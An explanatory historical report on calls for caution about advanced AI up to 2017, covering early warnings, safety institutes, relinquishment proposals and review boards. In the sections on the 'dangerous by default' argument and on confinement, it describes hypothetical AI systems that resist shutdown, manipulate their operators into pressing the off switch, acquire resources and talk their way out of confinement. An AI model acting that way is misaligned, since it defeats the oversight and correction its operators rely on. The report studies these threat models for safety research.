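# Western calls for caution in building advanced AI up to the mid-2010s: who made them, what safeguards they proposed and how policy responded

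## Background: the people, the terms and the period

Between about 2000 and early 2017, people in North America and Europe argued over how carefully to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that had previously required a human mind. Philosophers and programmers founded institutes to study the danger. Scientific societies convened panels, companies made promises, campaigners asked for a ban on certain weapons, and towards the end of the period legislators and governments wrote reports. These groups disagreed about how soon such systems would arrive, whether the danger came from the machines or their owners, and whether the remedy was mathematics, professional ethics or law, or whether none was needed yet.

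### What counted as a call for caution

In this report, a call for caution is a public argument that the people who build, fund or govern AI should take some precaution they would not otherwise take. Precautions range from setting up a review board to halting a whole line of research. A novel about a robot revolt does not qualify, nor does a scientist's remark that AI may be dangerous, unless it recommends a course of action. Some of the famous early warnings barely meet this definition.

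Institutes, scientific societies, companies and campaign groups made voluntary efforts. They could persuade, publish and pay for research, but they could not compel a rival laboratory to do anything. Legislatures, ministries and international bodies made governmental efforts, which could in principle lead to binding rules. In practice the distinction was less clear. British public funding councils sponsored a set of principles for roboticists that had no legal force, and in February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on robots but did not pass one itself. On advanced AI, governmental efforts produced mostly reports and recommendations in these years.

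### The basic terms

A narrow AI is a system that performs well at one kind of task. The standard example is a chess program that can do nothing else. Such systems can already do harm faster than a supervisor can react. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions the automated trading that contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, including tasks new to it. Such a system might learn a paralegal's job in one month and a laboratory technician's in the next, without engineers rebuilding it in between. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat narrow and general AI as two separate categories, and acknowledge that they do so for simplicity.

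The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as something far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It would be better at physics than any physicist and better at negotiating than any diplomat. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes his definition, which does not specify how a superintelligence would be built. Most writers of the period used similarly informal descriptions, so much of the argument about what a superintelligence would do relied on a concept that nobody knew how to measure.

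The intelligence explosion is the conjectured process in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI again, until it leaves humans behind. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason why it might look harmless for a long time, and a little arithmetic shows the point. Suppose that a design project takes people 100 months, and that machines can do their share of the work in no time. When machines do half of the work, the project still takes 50 months. When they do 99 per cent of it, the project takes one month. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, and nearly all of the acceleration comes at the end. (The sum is a best case for the machines, since real ones need time too.)

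How fast this would happen strongly affected what people proposed. In a "hard takeoff", as Sotala and Yampolskiy use the term, an AI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a "soft takeoff", machines also become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep correcting them. Someone who expects a hard takeoff will want the safety problem solved beforehand, while a soft takeoff leaves time to introduce rules piecemeal. Concern about both scenarios drew on the idea of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

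### Turing, Wiener and Good

These worries are much older than the organisations. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He proposed no safeguard in the talk. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a chronology on the web forum LessWrong, lists the talk as an early statement that machines could go quickly from thinking to ruling.

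In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued from the example of checkers programs. These programs learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener thought a machine only had to be faster than people to be dangerous, not cleverer. If it finishes its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, the person who could switch it off may not have the information to see that they should. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

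Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production. He also considered a learning machine in control of nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games because there would be too few real wars to learn from, and if the games' scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. He concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. He added that human understanding of the machines should keep pace with their performance, and that scientists should not assume that faster progress is always better. This was all advice to individuals, and he did not propose that anyone check whether they followed it.

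I. J. Good, a British statistician and a wartime colleague of Turing's, made the argument that later writers repeated most. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965 and published in 1966, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The last step is weak because further improvements might become harder to find faster than the designers improve, in which case there would be no explosion. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott's objection that there are no good examples of algorithms open to indefinite improvement.

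Although Good saw a need for safeguards, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He discussed this condition in other papers. In 1959 he had written that the important thing was to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he considered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. He answered that it could recommend operators who had no fear of losing their jobs and later replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its motivation instead. He hoped that others would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he suggested that someone start an association for the purpose.

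These warnings seem to have produced no organisation. Why is partly guesswork, but some of the reasons are fairly plain. Turing and Wiener never asked for one. Wiener had decided to give the dangers "the greatest publicity", as he put it in his autobiography (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017), and he could do that alone. He considered the trade unions, which had an obvious stake in automation, but judged their officials totally unprepared for the larger questions it raised, in a text reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

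There was also very little to oversee. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a series in which Turing was one of five speakers. Another, Maurice Wilkes, said one could count the world's working electronic computers on the fingers of one hand. A third, Douglas Hartree, assured listeners that the machines followed their instructions literally and blindly. The public was curious about computers. Talks on the station that carried the series drew perhaps 90,000 people, and the BBC broadcast 24 programmes on computers and related subjects between 1946 and 1956. But an association needs something to do, and Burden and colleagues consider most thought about human-level AI before 2000 extremely speculative, with neither the formal theory nor the observations to support a research programme.

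Good did ask, but in the middle of a paper that also covered thirteen generations of computers and a scheme for world peace by computer. The first organisation in the *Timeline of AI safety*, a web chronology of the field, dates from July 2000. By then, people with these interests had been meeting on internet mailing lists for most of a decade. Over the following years, wealthy donors such as the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn paid for much of the work.

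### Three classes of safeguard

By 2014 there were enough proposals for Sotala and Yampolskiy to sort them into three classes: action by society, limits that people place on a system from outside, and designing the system itself to be safe. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the survey comes from one of the camps, but its classes are also useful for classifying the other camps' proposals.

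Action by society covers regulating research, integrating AI into existing institutions, merging people with machines, and relinquishment, which means deciding not to pursue a line of research at all. In the survey, this category also includes "do nothing". A law requiring laboratories to obtain a licence before trying to build a general AI would be an example of regulation.

The usual external limit was confinement, in which engineers run the system on a computer with no network connection and let it exchange text with a few operators. Good's doubts about the off switch apply here as well, and the writer Vernor Vinge made them more specific in 1993. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, given years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, tested this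 between 2002 and 2005 by playing the captive machine, and the *Timeline of AI safety* records three games in which the person guarding him let him out. These games are evidence of how persuadable people are, and only indirect evidence about machines.

The survey considers two approaches to safe internal design the most promising in the long term. One is to give the AI a human-like architecture. The other is value learning, in which a system works out what people want from evidence about them instead of following a rule that its makers fixed in advance. Wiener had already given the reason for avoiding fixed rules. A superintelligent machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, for example, might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

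Sotala and Yampolskiy add that making only some general AIs safe does not help much. A proposal must also explain how nearly all of them will be safe, or what will stop the rest from doing serious harm. A perfect design in one laboratory does not change what other laboratories build, so even people who saw the problem as one of engineering needed some answer from the first class.

### Timeline, 2000 to February 2017

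The *Timeline of AI safety* supplies most of these dates. It has no entry for the panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the weapons campaign or either parliament, so a reader who relied on it alone would think the debate involved only institutes, donors and technology companies.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Bill Joy, a computer scientist, publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* | Voluntary |
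| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Voluntary |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Voluntary |
| 2008–2009 | An AAAI panel considers the long-term future of AI | Voluntary |
| September 2010 | British research councils bring together experts who draft principles of robotics | Governmental, without legal force |
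| April 2013 | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots begins | Voluntary |
| January 2014 | Google announces that it has bought the AI company DeepMind, and sets up an AI ethics board | Voluntary |
| May 2014 | States hold their first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva | Governmental |
| July–September 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears | Voluntary |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference in Puerto Rico; an open letter on research priorities appears | Voluntary |
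| December 2015 | The founders of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory, announce it to the public | Voluntary |
| June 2016 | Researchers release "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Voluntary |
| September 2016 | Technology companies announce the Partnership on AI | Voluntary |
| October 2016 | The White House issues two reports on AI, and a House of Commons committee publishes one on robotics and AI | Governmental |
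| January 2017 | A conference at Asilomar, California, leads to 23 principles for AI | Voluntary |
| February 2017 | The European Parliament asks for civil law rules on robotics | Governmental |

The Singularity Institute and its allies wanted researchers to work out how to make a general AI safe before anyone built one. Joy and a few others wanted to restrict or abandon the most dangerous research. Many AI researchers preferred to govern themselves through professional panels, shared principles and more work on safety. Some lawyers and legislators thought that robots and AI needed legally binding rules. Human rights and disarmament groups focused on autonomous weapons rather than general AI. They sought a treaty against these weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2016 the United States and British governments chose to fund research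 and monitor progress while holding off on broad new laws. Many critics rejected the alarm, some because they thought general AI was too remote to plan for and others because they thought the alarm distracted from more immediate harms.

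## Institutes that wanted safety solved before general AI was built

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the oldest of the organisations that warned about general AI, originally wanted to build it. The institute, called MIRI since 2013, says its founders aimed in 2000 to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It later put safety first, and two university centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, took up the same concern.

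### From building AI to warning about it

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument for haste that he held as a teenager in 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so that possibility could be ignored. If life does have a meaning, philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people should build a superintelligence that could. He thought an opponent who said that the machine might kill everyone had to be claiming either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right, and neither was a reason to stop. He also feared that weapons based on nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would arrive before superintelligence did. He later saw that his argument relied on an unstated and mistaken assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what it ought to do would then do it.

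He changed his mind in stages. In 2001 he still thought of a "friendly" AI, one that reliably benefits people, as a kind of insurance. According to his essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he broke with this view while writing a science fiction story about a device that forced a chosen outcome to happen without thinking. He compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence and saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process, whether or not the outcome is good. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He says he is unsure of the order of events and even of the year.

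The institute changed more slowly than its founder. MIRI dates its turn towards safety to between 2000 and 2003, but Burden and colleagues think it unclear when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI. The mission statements in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a web chronology, suggest a gradual shift. Until 2006 the mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In 2008 the institute helped to found OpenCog, a project on the architecture of thinking machines led by the institute's own director of research, Ben Goertzel. The 2010 statement added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. Even the 2013 version kept open the option of building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". The founders did not oppose building such a machine, but they had decided that they did not know how to make one safe.

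They had very little money. Peter Thiel led a drive in the winter of 2005–2006 that matched donations up to $100,000, and five years later Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000. In 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's entire match. At least four of its major donors in 2013 had first found it through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky was publishing in instalments online. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for a general audience. It then sold the conference, changed its name and concentrated on mathematics.

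### Oxford and Cambridge

In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), a former member, recounts the Oxford institute's history and warns that his account is biased and incomplete. Nick Bostrom opened the institute in 2005 with three years of funding from the donor James Martin, provided through the Oxford school that bore Martin's name. In the early years Bostrom had three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was funding a project on it.

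AI became one of the institute's main subjects almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, and the institute hired its first two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The chapter was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller.

Between 2005 and 2016 about 60 per cent of the institute's money came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from private donors and 20 per cent from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin was worried that insurers all relied on the same models of catastrophe, a concern that had little to do with AI. Excluding the grants that followed the book, the sums Sandberg lists total a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year. In 2015 researchers at the institute won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's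 first round of grants, and in 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff. From 2020 its university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with seed money from Tallinn. The Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Rees was skeptical of predictions of runaway AI. Burden and colleagues recount that his book *Our Final Century* placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the visionary fringe, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. But the centre also studied other dangers, and someone could think an AI catastrophe unlikely and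 still want the risk studied.

### The argument that general AI is dangerous by default

Yudkowsky's papers, Omohundro's work on the behaviour of goal-seeking systems and Bostrom's book together argue that general AI would be harmful by default, meaning that harm is likely unless designers take particular steps to prevent it, even if nobody involved intends harm. The argument has five premises, and each met a serious objection.

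The argument for caution begins with the claim that people could build general AI this century. Employers had a lasting reason to want it, because it would save them the cost of redesigning a narrow system for each new task. Computers also seemed to be getting close to the necessary power. Bostrom estimated the brain's effective capacity at about 10^17 operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated it at 10^14. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed about 10^16 arithmetical operations per second, although Sotala and Yampolskiy caution that nobody can reliably convert between the two measures.

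Sceptics answered that researchers lacked the knowledge to build a general AI, not the hardware, despite great progress on narrow AI. The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors compared the expectation of general AI this century to religious faith. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that experts disagreed so much about the date that expertise did not seem to help. Someone who predicts an event decades away does not find out whether the prediction was right in time to learn from it. They conclude that nobody was entitled to be sure that general AI was near or that it was far off. This argument works well against certainty that general AI will not happen, but it does not supply a probability, and someone could accept all of it and still put the chance this century at 5 per cent.

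Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more capable machine need not have better goals. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Many people find this hard to believe. They reason that a person who can run a laboratory can also ask whether the work is worth doing, and that a machine with every human mental ability could ask this too and would surely notice that paperclips are pointless.

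Bostrom thought that an agent could reflect indefinitely on a strong enough desire without giving it up. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people often understand each other's values and still disagree. Neither side had experimental evidence, since no such machine existed. The thesis is also only about what is possible. If it is true, nobody can rely on intelligence alone to make a machine kind, but it does not establish how likely engineers trying to build something useful are to end up with something monstrous.

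To make the case that harm was likely as well as possible, the institutes drew on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would come to behave alike. Most goals are easier to achieve if a machine stays switched on, gathers resources, improves its own abilities and keeps anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Such a machine could harm people without hating them, since they are, in Yudkowsky's words, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

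Bostrom used the paperclip machine to show that rewording the instruction may not help. If its owners tell it to make as many paperclips as possible, it turns the Earth into a factory. If they tell it to make one million and then shut down, it can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it takes over the planet to count better.

An off switch raises a similar difficulty, which Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues described in terms of scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine expects its ordinary plan to score 50 points. If shutdown scores 20, the machine will resist it, and if shutdown scores 80, the machine will provoke its owners into pressing the button. Setting shutdown at exactly 50 does not solve the problem if the machine can take a gamble that scores 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 50 on average, the same as the plan. But a machine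 that can get its owners to press the button whenever it loses will score either 100 or 50, an average of 75, so it will prefer the gamble to the plan.

All of this assumes a machine that pursues one measure of success as hard as it can. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously work like that. Omohundro's reply came from economics. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with tea, he pays to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the same drink and three pennies fewer. Omohundro argued that a machine that understood this would make its own preferences consistent, and so become more like one that maximises a single measure. Roko, commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objected that he had seen no evidence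 that self-modifying minds end up this way. The objection is fair, since inconsistency does harm only if somebody is there to exploit it. The assumption is more convincing for systems that engineers train to maximise a score, and a good deal of AI research was already about training such systems.

Even a relentless machine would be welcome if it had the right goal, so much depends on whether people can specify one. Yudkowsky argued that people value many different things and that leaving out just one could spoil the result. For example, an AI that respected nearly everything people care about except novelty might fill the solar system with minds endlessly repeating a single perfect experience. He used this example to answer the suggestion that preserving a small core of values would be enough, since values change between generations anyway. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should instead work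 out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues note that he left open how much agreement this "coherent extrapolated volition" required, and that he meant it more as a philosophy of design than as a blueprint.

Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. If they asked it to end world hunger, for example, it would know that they didn't want it to kill the hungry. But it would still act on the goal its makers had given it earlier, perhaps when it was too limited to understand them. If a machine understood what people meant well before it became powerful, engineers might be able to build its goal out of that understanding. Readers still argue about whether Bostrom ruled this out. One of them, in a dispute over *Varieties of Doom*, an essay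 on LessWrong, infers from his wording that he did.

The last premise is that AI could gain power quickly. Besides Good's intelligence explosion, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two routes that don't require smarter software. In a hardware overhang, computers are already so cheap by the time somebody writes a general AI that its owners can run thousands or millions of copies at once. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines. If the first redesign takes two years and doubles the machine's speed, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the total stays under four years however many redesigns follow. Physical limits would eventually stop this, and people would slow it down long before then if the factories still depended on human workers.

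Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion for another reason. He argued that people have improved their thinking a little but have never been able to rewrite the brain processes behind it. A mind that could edit itself would be improving its own ability to make improvements. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with him online in November and December 2008. Hanson thought AI might make the economy double in months instead of years, but saw this as a transition like the Industrial Revolution and doubted that it was a major danger. J. Storrs Hall, another writer on AI, argued that a lone machine would do better to specialise and trade than to work on improving itself.

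Hall's point makes a takeover by a single AI less likely but doesn't make people much safer, because, as he also said, a community of AIs trading with each other could improve together and leave people behind. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that such machines would not have to be superintelligent. They could copy themselves and perhaps seize other computers. This kind of spread can be fast, as when the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A slow transition might also be dangerous, since competition could favour the AIs that cared least about people. Of the five premises, the argument therefore depends least on this one, because even with more time people would still need to know how to make AI safe.

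### The asteroid comparison

A person could have doubts about every premise and still think the subject worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued this by comparing general AI with asteroids. Few people think it silly to study asteroid impacts, even though the odds of a disastrous one are low. Many models give an impact that would threaten civilisation once every 500,000 years or less often, which is a chance of at most 0.02 per cent per century. Some models allow for one every 100,000 years, or about 0.1 per cent per century.

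A sceptic might allow a one in ten chance that anyone will build general AI this century, a one in ten chance that it would then gain great power, and a one in ten chance that it would use that power disastrously. Together these make a one in a thousand chance of disaster, which equals the higher asteroid figure and is five times the lower. To get well below one in a thousand, the sceptic has to be very confident that at least one of the steps would not happen, and the record of expert prediction gave little support for such confidence.

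That is a good reply to people who thought the whole subject absurd, but it does not show that AI was more dangerous than asteroids. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare the chance of an impact with the chance that somebody would develop general AI, and add only that a hard takeoff afterwards was reasonably likely. An impact of that size is a catastrophe by definition, whereas general AI is one only if the other premises hold. The evidence for AI is also weaker, because astronomers can count craters and track objects, while the sceptic's three estimates of one tenth and their product are only opinions.

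The comparison also does not show that early research would help. An asteroid survey makes measurable progress with each orbit it calculates, but in 2014 nobody could have said what it would mean to have solved half of the problem of AI safety. A survey also doesn't require anyone to give up anything valuable, so the comparison supports spending modest sums on research but offers little guidance on whether to restrict AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy claimed no more than this, concluding that the topic was at the very least worth studying.

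### Safety first, by research

The institutes mostly asked for researchers and the money to pay them. The Singularity Institute wanted a research community for safe general AI, and in November 2012 it held the first of a series of workshops on the mathematics of how a machine might reason about itself. The Oxford institute organised its own conferences and began publishing at AI conferences, because AI practitioners doubted that the subject had any real science in it. Yudkowsky wanted the research to start early because it might show that whole classes of design were unsafe, and it would be better to learn this before companies had invested heavily in them.

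These requests rested on a principle that Bostrom called differential technological development. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute and the researcher Anna Salamon later extended the idea from technologies to knowledge, arguing that work on making AI safe should outpace work on making it capable.

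The principle concerns which arrives first, general AI or a reliable way of making it safe. Suppose that general AI is due in 2060 and the safety method in 2070, which leaves ten dangerous years. If a worldwide recession delays both by a decade, the gap stays the same. If extra researchers bring the safety work forward to 2055, the gap disappears without any slowing of AI. Slowing AI alone by more than ten years would also remove it. The principle therefore supports either research or restriction, as long as it changes the order.

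Bostrom had also argued in a 2003 paper that delay in itself does little harm, because the resources humanity might one day use are so vast that reaching them later wastes only a small part, while extinction loses everything. Yudkowsky had thought the opposite in 1997, when it seemed to him that each year without superintelligence meant more deaths. Bostrom's conclusion depends on giving great weight to people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, and hopes AI will cure their diseases, has more reason to hurry.

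It is often hard to tell which work is protective. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which might give a dangerous AI more machines to take over or might be harder to attack. Goertzel and a co-author argued for developing general AI sooner, while hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress slow. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer, is also hard to classify. The Oxford institute published a roadmap for it in 2008. If emulation came before general AI, a team of emulated safety researchers could run much faster than ordinary people and gain years of working time. But such a team would hold enormous power, and people who could edit and copy their own minds might not keep the values they started with. Safety research can also increase the danger. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private by default,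 out of concern about what others might do with them.

The institutes preferred research to a ban partly because they thought it more achievable. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), Yudkowsky said that even if he could decree laws, he could not see how any reasonable one would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers. He would have preferred a well-paid research project on an island, whose members could work on general AI without publishing results that brought the danger closer.

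Sotala and Yampolskiy describe further obstacles to regulation. Nobody had found a clear line between narrow and general AI that a law could use, and an AI laboratory is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. A country that stopped its research might give the advantage to one that continued. They still supported regulation in general, and Yampolskiy had proposed review boards for AI research. But most academics did not regard general AI as a serious threat, so a law was unlikely.

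The institutes also wanted the benefits of general AI. A permanent ban would have meant giving up those benefits, which had attracted Yudkowsky in the first place, and the Singularity Institute had always based its mission on the assumption that somebody would eventually build general AI. Doing the safety research first could bring both safety and the benefits, if the research finished in time.

MIRI now believes that the safety problem is not on track to be solved before companies build superintelligence. Its leaders became pessimistic in 2020 about both their own research and the field's. The institute calls for everyone to stop developing AI until the problem is solved.

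## Proposals to restrict or give up dangerous AI research

In April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute was founded, Bill Joy argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that people should give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (Joy, 2000). Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his early software had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Other writers later proposed boards, agencies and a treaty that would restrict such work without necessarily ending it.

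### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage on how people might lose control of their machines. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. It does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a badly specified goal, so someone who rejected the institutes' argument could still accept it.

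Joy himself worried mostly that robots and engineered organisms could reproduce, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor "large facilities", so a small group could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec predicted.

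Joy considered whether people could escape the dangers by leaving the Earth, but thought their problems could follow them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, and accepted that this meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

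His best precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had concluded that such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would add to the threats against it. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Nuclear weapons were a less encouraging precedent. In 1946 the United Nations received a plan for international control of nuclear work but never adopted it, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

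The biological precedent has two weaknesses. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme going. The convention also required armies to give up a weapon, whereas Joy's proposal would require companies to give up products. Joy recognised the second problem, writing that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work, and that robotics does not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, with new protection for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the ban. He did not say which robotics projects would have to stop or who would decide.

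### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil (2000) agreed with most of Joy's account of the dangers, and wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he understood Joy to want to end whole fields such as nanotechnology, while he himself would give up only particular dangerous things within a field.

He argued that nanotechnology was not a single project that someone could cancel, because many industries were moving towards it through miniaturisation. He also said that abandoning bioengineering would deny treatments to people with cancer, and that a company or country that gave up technological progress would ruin itself economically. A broad ban, he warned, would drive research underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

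As an example of what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, Kurzweil cited a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a replicator has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them. Regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance would provide further protection. Kurzweil was somewhat reassured by the record of computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

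These rules suit nanotechnology because engineers can define the forbidden object. Kurzweil gave no equivalent for AI. Governments could forbid programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers, but that would not stop a machine that stayed where it was and gave its owners persuasive bad advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil doubted whether regulation and partial relinquishment would be enough for general AI. He thought the best hope for the time being was to foster good values in the society that would build it. His warning about underground research also applies to narrow bans, although they give fewer people a reason to work in secret.

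Other critics doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, in remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, argued that if people could not say whether cars had been good or bad on balance, they could not decide in advance which new inventions to give up. But Joy did not need a full account of costs and benefits, since people can be unsure whether cars were worth it and still be sure that they do not want an engineered plague. General AI was a harder case because people also disagreed about whether it posed a danger of extinction at all. The philosopher Max More was harsher than Dertouzos. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called Joy ignorant of earlier thinking about future technologies and described Joy's ideas about relinquishment as unrealistic.

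### Boards, agencies and a treaty

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, proposed a law requiring scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic risks assessment board, which would forbid any project it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. Board members could reasonably disagree about which risks are undue, for example whether a possible cure for a common disease justifies a one in a million chance of killing everyone. In a world of 6 billion people, that chance is equivalent, on average, to 6,000 deaths. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, however, Posner believed that dedicated efforts against the dangers of general AI could wait while people gathered more information.

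In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Yampolskiy and Fox rejected proposals to give all intelligent machines rights or moral responsibility and called for a science of safety engineering instead. They also wanted review boards like those universities use to oversee medical and social research on people. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the scheme, a board would decide whether a proposed project counted as research on general AI. If it did, the board could order supervision, limit funding or ban some or all of the work. The board would also encourage safety research.

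The medical model is an imperfect fit because a medical ethics committee mainly protects the people who take part in a study, while the danger from general AI would fall on people not involved in the experiment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) later based the structure of its proposed committee on biosafety committees, which deal with hazardous biological research, and added features from the committees that oversee research on human and animal subjects.

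Two other proposals were less detailed. In 2001 the sociologist James Hughes answered the call for relinquishment by arguing that governments should treat general AI like earlier technologies, with state agencies responsible for it and cooperating internationally. Each agency would have whatever tests and powers its legislature gave it. The lawyer Matthew Scherer later designed an agency that would certify AI systems. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted international regulation to ensure that general AIs valued the long-term well-being of humans. Inspectors would have needed some way to find out what a machine valued, because his test applied to its values rather than to the risk of the research. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that he did not go into much detail.

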